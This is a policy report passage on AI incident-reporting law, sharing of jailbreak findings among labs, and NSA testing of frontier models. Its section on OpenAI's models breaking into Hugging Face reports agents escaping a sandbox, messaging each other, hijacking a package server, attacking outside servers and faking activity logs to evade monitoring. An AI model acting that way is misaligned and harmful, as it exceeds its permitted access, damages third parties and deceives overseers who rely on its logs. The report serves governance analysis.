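### Federal law and the attempt to override the states

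The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement that covered dangerous capabilities. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House's newer testing framework is voluntary.

Some general reporting duties remain. For example, a listed company must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, and a 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours once CISA's rules are in force. Both duties concern attacks on the company's own systems, so neither would require a lab to report that its model can be prompted to help an attacker.

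The administration has tried to stop states from filling this gap. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has opposed every federal attempt to override them since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

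Congress could override the state laws. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state laws related to AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that the draft would extend the 2015 information-sharing act through fiscal 2035. SB 53 looks like a law about AI development, so the bill could well suspend its reporting duty. Congress was deadlocked in August, and the state laws still stood at the end of November.

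SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California may also accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, even if the federal reports never go to the state. New York's act has a similar provision. Either state could then stop receiving incident reports while its law remains in force.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A binding federal contract that forbids a lab from revealing a test result might therefore override the state's reporting requirement. Non-binding memoranda like those CAISI signed in 2024 probably would not, but the terms of its newer agreements are secret.

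### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and ran the models as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

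OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, dates the first warning signs to May, when an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The agents did this through Artifactory, a service that supplied the sandbox with software packages. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. By 5 July staff had found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests the next day.

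On 8 July the agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After new alerts on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

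It is harder to establish when any government knew. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions the affected companies, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, but no public authority. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it does not identify them.

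SB 53 was in force, but a state emergency-services official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The hack clearly fell outside three of the four categories. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and no one has suggested damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

The deception category is difficult to apply. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like a deceptive technique aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and this test was designed to elicit hacking, not the deception of OpenAI. The state would still have to find that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass casualties or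 $1 billion in damage. The case probably fails on that requirement, though Snow is not reported as saying so. If the incident had qualified and the 15-day reporting period had run from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it.

New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. Their 72-hour reporting deadline would have been 23 July, but New York's definition raises the same difficulty as California's.

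The argument that OpenAI had to report the breach is stronger under the EU's rules. GPT-5.6 was a commercial product, OpenAI had signed the Code, and the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 25 July. But the Act exempts research and testing of models before they reach the market, which probably covers the research model. A report is also required only if the breach led to one of the harms in Article 3. It arguably caused serious harm to property, and it arguably infringed data-protection rights if the agents took personal data. OpenAI's chronology doesn't mention the AI Office. In July, the Commission could not yet issue fines for failing to report.

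Data-breach laws generally place reporting duties on the company that holds the data, in this case Hugging Face. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack, but on the available evidence no AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell a government about it. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar break-ins by their own models, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not made public.

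### Proposals to widen the duty

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed trigger as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near misses. But the proposal concerns what a model does on its own, so a user's jailbreak would still fall outside it.

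In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include requiring more incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They are not yet law, and the announcement does not say whether reporting would extend to jailbreaks.

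There is a reasonable case for not requiring labs to report most jailbreaks. Testers find them constantly, and an emergency-services office that received every one would have trouble picking out those that matter. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information as one of the choices California still has to make. The case is much weaker for universal jailbreaks of the safeguards against biological or chemical weapons, which are rarer. The original RAISE bill shows that a legislature can require reports based on evidence of increased risk without requiring one every time a model fails to refuse.

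## How do companies share such findings with one another?

The law seldom requires a lab to report a jailbreak, so rival labs usually hear about one only if somebody chooses to tell them. Other industries have exchanged security warnings for decades through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), each serving one industry. The leading AI developers have a smaller, private arrangement, and the US government has proposed an ISAC for AI.

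### How banks warn each other

ISACs grew out of Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998 to protect infrastructure such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. Private companies owned most of this infrastructure and saw most of the attacks on it, so the directive encouraged them to pool what they knew. Financial firms opened their centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

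FS-ISAC's members include thousands of banks, insurers and payment companies. If criminals email new malware to one bank's staff, the bank's analysts can send FS-ISAC the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the malicious file. They can leave out the bank's name, which makes reporting easier for a firm that fears alarming customers or being sued. Other members then block the address and the file, often automatically, before the criminals reach them.

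Warnings carry a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a code that security teams use worldwide to limit onward sharing:

- Red information is only for the people who took part in the exchange.
- Recipients of amber information may tell colleagues and clients who need to know, or only colleagues if the sender marks it "strict".
- Green information may go to the wider security community, but not to the public.
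- Clear information has no limit.

The code relies mostly on trust, since other members may stop confiding in one that ignores it. FS-ISAC also exchanges warnings with the government, mainly the Treasury and CISA. Some FS-ISAC staff have held security clearances, so agencies could brief them on classified threats.

### Members who take more than they give

The number of attacks ISACs prevent is hard to measure, because an attack that a warning stopped leaves little trace. Most of the evidence comes from participants, who often cite the attacks on American banks' websites in 2012 and 2013, when the banks used FS-ISAC to compare details of the hostile traffic.

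Incentives are a better-documented problem. A bank that submits a warning pays to prepare it and risks embarrassment, while the benefit goes to everyone else. The economists Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled this choice in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). They found that sharing can make security cheaper for all the firms, but that without an added incentive each firm will try to rely on the others.

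The US government's exchange fits that prediction. Automated Indicator Sharing, run by the Department of Homeland Security, sends technical warnings directly between participants' computers. Companies may contribute, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the programme mainly distributes warnings from government agencies. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume of warnings shared had fallen by more than 90% in two years, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Some groups, such as the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, address this problem by requiring members to contribute.

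### Protections under the 2015 information-sharing act

A company that warns a competitor might worry about a lawsuit or an antitrust investigation. If it warns the government, it might also worry that a journalist will obtain the report or a regulator will use it against the company. The 2015 information-sharing act addresses all of these fears, but only for information about cyber threats that a company shares for a cybersecurity purpose.

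Under the U.S. Code, nobody can sue a private company for sharing such information in accordance with the act. Exchanging it with a competitor does not breach antitrust law, though companies still may not fix prices, organise a boycott or swap customer lists. Federal and state public-records laws do not apply to it. Before sharing it, a company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Recipients outside the federal government must respect any lawful limits the company sets, so a colour code has some legal force.

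The act also bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, although they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules. If a jailbreak report qualified for protection, an AI lab could argue that officials may not rely on it to restrict the model.

A company's protection from lawsuits when it shares a finding with the federal government depends on how it shares it. Under the act, electronic reports are generally supposed to go through the Department of Homeland Security, so a lab that emails a finding to CAISI may not be protected. The act does not require anyone to share findings or to do anything about warnings they receive.

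These protections first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Companies could still share, but could no longer rely on the act when they did, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Congress revived the act on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). After a second gap of a few days, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026 that retroactively covered the earlier lapse. Another stopgap bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026). A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend the act to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026).

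Most of Congress does not seem to oppose the act. Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed until 2035, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to do so. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul is due to give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. His expected successor, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

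So far the uncertainty seems to have done limited harm. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that existing sharing had not changed much but new organisations may have been put off. AI companies are among the newcomers, so they may be affected more than banks with 20-year-old arrangements.

### Does the act cover a jailbreak?

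The act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which include information needed to describe "a method of defeating a security control". It does not mention AI, but this definition seems to cover jailbreaks, because a jailbreak defeats a safeguard.

The difficulty is the definition of a security control, which PolicyRisk's *§650 Definitions* reproduces. Such a control protects "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of an information system or its information" against unauthorised interference. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents protects people rather than an information system. When a jailbreak gets past it, the lab's computers keep working and nobody has broken into them. A lab could reply that the classifier keeps dangerous information confidential, but that stretches the meaning of "confidential", since the model learned much of that information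 from public sources.

The argument for protection is stronger if the jailbreak gets a model to help with hacking. The definition refers to "an information system", which need not belong to the lab. A classifier that stops a model from writing attack code helps protect hospitals' and banks' systems, so defeating it arguably defeats a security control.

Congress also excluded from "cybersecurity threat" any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Someone who tricks a chatbot into writing a crude poem has probably done nothing more than that. On this reading, the kinds of finding that labs might share fall under the act to very different degrees:

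| Finding | Does the act probably protect sharing it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a model finds in a bank's software | Yes | It is an ordinary software vulnerability |
| Hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent | Yes | They let an outsider interfere with a computer system |
| The methods of a hacker who misuses a model | Yes | They describe an attack on computer systems |
| A jailbreak that unlocks help with cyberattacks | Arguably | The safeguard helps protect other people's systems |
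| A jailbreak that unlocks help with chemical weapons | Probably not | The danger is to people rather than computers |
| Evidence that a model can help design a pathogen | No | It does not concern a cyber threat |

Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wants Congress to update them. Daniel's example is a distillation attack, in which a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers without permission.

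Representative Bob Latta proposed a more direct remedy in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about defined AI security risks in good faith. It would also exempt some coordination to reduce those risks. Such coordination could be more controversial than sharing warnings, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products can harm customers even when its purpose is safety.

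### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies have been trying for some time to build their own system for sharing findings. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early policy statement, said that developers needed a way to tell each other about significant risks and their remedies, and that Anthropic was testing one with other labs. The Frontier Model Forum later notified researchers at its member companies when Anthropic published details of several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse.

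In March 2025 the Forum's six members signed a formal agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary and deliberately narrow. The agreement is meant to manage severe risks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It therefore covers the biological and chemical findings that the 2015 act probably leaves out.

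The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the permitted uses include strengthening safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. A member may generate training examples from what it receives if the examples address a known safety gap. The limits are presumably there so a company can describe a weakness without worrying that a rival will use it to improve a product or win over a customer. The agreement can bind the six companies to confidentiality, but unlike a statute, it can't exempt them from antitrust law or stop a regulator from using what it learns.

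The Forum has not published the agreement, and there is little public evidence of its effects. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. It also reported that they had used the channel to develop test datasets for questions that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The Forum gave no figures for how many jailbreaks members had shared, how quickly they shared them, or how evenly they contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether free-riding is a problem.

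The best-known use of the channel concerns distillation. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. The companies have a safety reason to do this, because a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. They also have a strong commercial reason, so the case doesn't show that they would share as readily when a warning helps only their rivals.

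Two months later Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that antitrust law had prevented even basic conversations in the industry about countering distillation, according to Legis1. This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's report, but the companies may have felt able to exchange signs of copying and not to discuss a joint response. If they agreed to refuse the same customers, for example, it could look like a boycott. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to share. He also asked when the public could obtain information that a company gives the government voluntarily.

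The Forum's sharing is also limited by its membership. SpaceXAI and Chinese developers do not belong, and FAR.AI's testers found SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 very cheap to jailbreak. A report of a jailbreak that works on several companies' models could therefore reach all six members and still leave other popular models exposed. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. Members' findings do not always stay within the industry. Amazon and Anthropic both belong, yet Amazon's report on Fable 5 soon reached US officials, as a later section describes.

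### The planned ISAC for AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called for an AI-ISAC to spread information about AI security threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the project was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

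Some potential users of a new centre doubt that it is necessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the response to the plan from the information technology industry's ISAC (IT-ISAC), argues for using the existing ISACs. Meserole also argued for strengthening existing channels, saying that companies already trust them and that a new institution would take longer to work. This argument is reasonable for warnings about AI-assisted attacks. A hospital needs to know that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its software, whether or not a model found the flaw, and it can learn this from the health industry's ISAC. Existing ISACs are less suited to sharing jailbreaks, because most of their members cannot change the models they use.

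CISA has its own channel, at least formally. In January 2025, it published an AI collaboration playbook through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and foreign governments (CISA, 2025). The playbook sets out voluntary procedures for companies to share information about AI-related cyber threats. Because it concerns cybersecurity, it would be a poor fit for a chemical-weapons jailbreak.

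CISA may also have less capacity to run such a channel than when it wrote the playbook. Daniel said it was issuing fewer alerts because its staff and funding had been cut. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that called for a larger role for CISA, as the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres. Software flaws have their own federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which the next section covers.

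### When a contract forbids the warning

A company that wants to warn others may be bound by a nondisclosure agreement. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations took part.

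Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that the agreement stopped participants from warning others about serious flaws. He gave the example of a large hospital that learns of a weakness in widely used software but is not allowed to tell a smaller hospital that runs the same program. The smaller hospital might never get access to Mythos, or might lack the money and staff to use it.

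The 2015 act would not have solved this because it expressly leaves contracts in force. Even if the act protected a partner from other lawsuits, the partner could still have breached its agreement with Anthropic.

Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, partners can now share the flaws they find with regulators, companies in their industry, open-source maintainers and the public. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, presents the change as a response to the letter. But American Banker reports that Anthropic had told partners about the change in the days before Gottheimer released the letter on 18 May, so the letter's influence is hard to judge.

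The original terms evidently did not prevent all disclosure. Before the change became public, Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had published 26 vulnerabilities in one advisory; it usually publishes fewer than five a month. The agreement was probably a greater obstacle when a flaw affected software that many organisations used. Anthropic had a reason for caution, because publishing a flaw before a patch exists helps attackers. But a rule could require participants to wait for a patch, or to warn only vetted recipients, without forbidding all sharing. Gottheimer accepted that recipients would need vetting, and asked OpenAI to allow similar sharing in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

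The reported change concerns flaws that Mythos finds in other software. It does not clearly let a partner share a jailbreak of Mythos itself, and it does not help researchers bound by the labs' confidential bounty programmes.

### Where the ISAC model fits AI

Anonymity works for FS-ISAC because a warning could have come from any of thousands of firms. It is much harder to maintain in the Forum, which has six members. A useful report on a jailbreak may describe how a model refused, what its classifiers missed or which tools it could use, and any of these details could identify the company. The Forum could remove them, but other members might then be unable to reproduce the attack.

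Members of a small group can more easily notice when one of them never contributes, and they could make sharing a condition of membership, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does. But a large developer that refuses to join leaves a much bigger gap than a bank that stays out of FS-ISAC, because hundreds of millions of people may use that developer's models.

AI developers also compete more directly than banks do on the matters they would discuss. Few customers choose a bank for its malware filters, and a successful attack on one bank can damage confidence in all of them. A lab that reports a dangerous capability may reveal how advanced its unreleased model is, and reporting a weakness in its safeguards gives rivals a selling point with business customers. The Forum's rules on permitted use address these risks, but a member would find it difficult to prove that a competitor had broken them.

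The hardest problem is that a jailbreak report may contain instructions for misuse. When a bank shares the address of a malicious website, recipients can block it, and criminals gain little from seeing the warning. But a universal jailbreak works for anyone who reads it until every affected company has improved its defences. Blocking the exact prompt doesn't help much, since an attacker can reword it. A system that automatically sends every warning to thousands of members would therefore be a bad way to share jailbreak reports.

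However, not everyone needs the prompt. The engineers who maintain a lab's safeguards do, though a few examples may be enough. A hospital that uses the model mainly needs to know that a safeguard has become unreliable, how serious the problem is, and what to switch off until the lab responds. The severity scale that several companies have drafted, which a later section describes, could help the hospital judge the seriousness. The labs could share working attacks among themselves under the equivalent of a red or amber label, and existing ISACs could distribute warnings without the dangerous details.

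Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would be modelled on the organisation that lets American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing reporting by The Information and others, describes plans for common standards on testing models and reporting incidents. Such a body could require its members to warn each other about serious jailbreaks, which the Forum's voluntary agreement does not. The companies have not said what powers it would have to enforce its standards.

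## What part do the NSA and other intelligence agencies play?

Before 2026, American intelligence agencies played a small part in testing commercial AI models. The NSA belonged to the TRAINS taskforce, but CAISI chaired it, and the labs' agreements were with CAISI. By August, the NSA's director had the power to decide which models needed special handling because of their hacking ability. In October, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, in charge of a task force on AI.

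### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

The Trump administration's shift towards AI oversight began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to the organisations in Project Glasswing because it was so good at hacking. According to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the model had exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities. The article calls the shift surprising, since Trump had until then removed guardrails to speed up American AI.

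Hacking is closer to the NSA's work than chemistry or biology are. The agency's staff look for flaws in software and use some of them to break into foreign systems, and this experience lets them judge whether an attack written by a model would work on a real target. That work also gives the agency conflicting interests, which a later section examines.

On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Officials were therefore influencing who could use a model before any order on the subject existed. Reports soon followed that the White House planned to vet models before release. In *Rapid Response* (2026), an episode of the legal podcast Scaling Laws, the hosts and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority for such vetting.

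Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, and the heads of five AI companies were invited to watch. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, while some executives were already flying to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call*, a Lawfare article by Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

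Others wanted the government to do more. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had just asked for mandatory testing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Trump signed it on 2 June. The main concession to its opponents seems to have been a shorter period of early government access. The final order allows 30 days, down from 90 in the draft, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains.

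### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of Executive Order 14409. Much of the order concerns defending computer systems, especially the government's own. Section 3, on testing AI models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a process in consultation with other agencies.

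They had to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and defence officials. NIST, which includes CAISI, has a consulting role in section 3 as a whole, but the order does not list it among those the director consults on this decision. The order does not name CAISI.

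The sentence that gives the director this power is ambiguous because "such a determination" comes immediately after a passage about sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O’Brien take the sentence to mean that the director decides which models are covered. Senator Budd reads it more broadly, as also letting the director decide when developers see their results. On that reading, the NSA could find a weakness in a model and not tell the lab.

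The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. Under it a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

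For example, a lab might plan to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. The government could have the model from 1 September, test it for dangerous abilities and use it to check its own systems for flaws. The banks and power companies would then use it to check theirs, and the public would normally get the model only after that. This is why Fenwick warns that a public release can in practice be delayed by more than 30 days.

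The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but does not specify them. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so if an unreleased model leaked from an agency, the lab would have to base a lawsuit on a separate contract or statute.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the next section describes.

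The order does not require a developer to fix what the testers find, or set a deadline for telling the developer about it. It also covers only hacking, so a model could be very good at designing pathogens and still fall below the threshold. Theo Bearman, one of the experts Rosen and O'Brien quote, wanted the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks too. Bearman also wanted the framework to set out how companies should act on findings before releasing a model further, and objected that the benchmarking had no apparent role for independent evaluators.

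Models that a company keeps for its own use are another gap. O'Brien asked the NSA to include them, because companies use their most capable models internally first and never release some of them. The order lets a developer submit any model "under development", but it bases the timing of the government's access on a planned release to partners, so it's unclear when the government would get access to a model with no planned release. The research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face had no planned release.

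### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) of the order directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse's tasks are to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and decide which patches should come first. The order gives it no role in handling jailbreaks.

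If a model finds a flaw in a program that many hospitals use, the clearinghouse could check the finding, make sure that other companies are not investigating the same flaw, and help get the patch to hospitals. But if a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model write attack code, hospitals have nothing to install, and only the model's developer can improve the safeguard. The clearinghouse is therefore probably the wrong place to report such a prompt, even though the same executive order covers both the clearinghouse and model testing.

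The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, under the name Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the implementing bodies as the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Frazier and Rozenshtein were puzzled that the Treasury was chosen to lead, and suggested that this might reflect Bessent's large influence on AI policy since Mythos.

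Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. According to SC Media, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would work with CISA's existing programmes. The lack of explanation about data protection matters because a central list of confirmed flaws would be very valuable to an attacker until the flaws are patched. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part because the company had promised to join the clearinghouse and give federal officials advance access to its threat reports.

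In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because AI models are finding flaws much faster than maintainers patch them. However, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out that hospitals often have small budgets and security teams, and that access to a powerful model won't make them safer unless they get help using it.

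### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and announced this two days later. It did not release the document, the measures used in the tests or the date companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* reported that an official said the tests would examine, among other things, whether a model can find vulnerabilities and penetrate outside networks.

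Officials previewed the framework for selected technology companies in August. They mostly did not invite smaller companies or open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting for this and describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The organisations argued that secrecy protects the largest labs, because their competitors have to prepare for rules they have not seen.

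The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about the framework, including which models it covers and whether it bars labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could end UK AISI's early access to American models.

The government has not published a list of participants. In late August the NSA's deputy director confirmed that the agency had a key role in the testing programme and wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The order provides for access only to covered frontier models, a much narrower group, although the NSA would have to test other models to find out whether they are covered.

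No public document explains how the NSA and CAISI divide the work. The order and CAISI's agreements suggest this arrangement:

| | NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework | Agreements with individual labs |
| Subject | Advanced cyber capabilities | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards more generally |
| Formal power over a model | The director decides whether it is a covered frontier model | None |
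| What the developer learns | Assessments, "as appropriate" | Results, in confidence |
| Companies known to take part | None officially named | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI |

The NSA's work overlaps considerably with CAISI's, since CAISI also tests for hacking ability and can pass its findings to the NSA through the TRAINS taskforce. A lab with a dangerous cyber finding may therefore have to tell both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem to have told both when they made progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which a later section covers.

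### GPT-5.6 and the review that came before the framework

The best-documented case of a government request changing a release predates the framework. OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it was starting with a limited preview for "a small group of trusted partners". It said it had told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

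Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes these statements. They confirm that OpenAI changed its plans at officials' request, but do not identify which agency asked or what it was worried about. The sequence closely matches the order's plan, with government access first, then trusted partners, then the public. So officials were applying something like the framework at least five weeks before they finished writing it.

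*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The order describes developers collaborating with the government to select partners, which suggests a joint decision.

### The intelligence director's task force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on what the administration calls "super intelligence", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Executive Order 14409 had given his office no role. Under it, the NSA acts as part of the Department of War and shares the work with the Treasury and CISA. Clayton's appointment moved the leadership of AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies. CISA, which helps design the benchmark, did not get a place on the task force.

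VandeHei (2026) argues in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December) that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" helped Clayton get the job, since Clayton oversees the agency. The inference is plausible, but the article cites nobody involved in the choice. Clayton's position doesn't by itself give the task force authority over releases. The order has the NSA's director designate covered models, and a president cannot give a task force licensing power without a basis in law.

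Clayton has at least publicly supported the arrangement. When OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement on encryption on 5 December, the White House circulated it with a statement in which Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

### Has the government secretly rejected models?

In the same article, VandeHei claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and says the reason for hiding it is not entirely clear.

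The article cites no source for this, named or unnamed, and gives no model, company or date. VandeHei had spent the week travelling between Washington and San Francisco and presumably heard it from people in government or at the labs, who may have seen the decisions firsthand or only heard about them.

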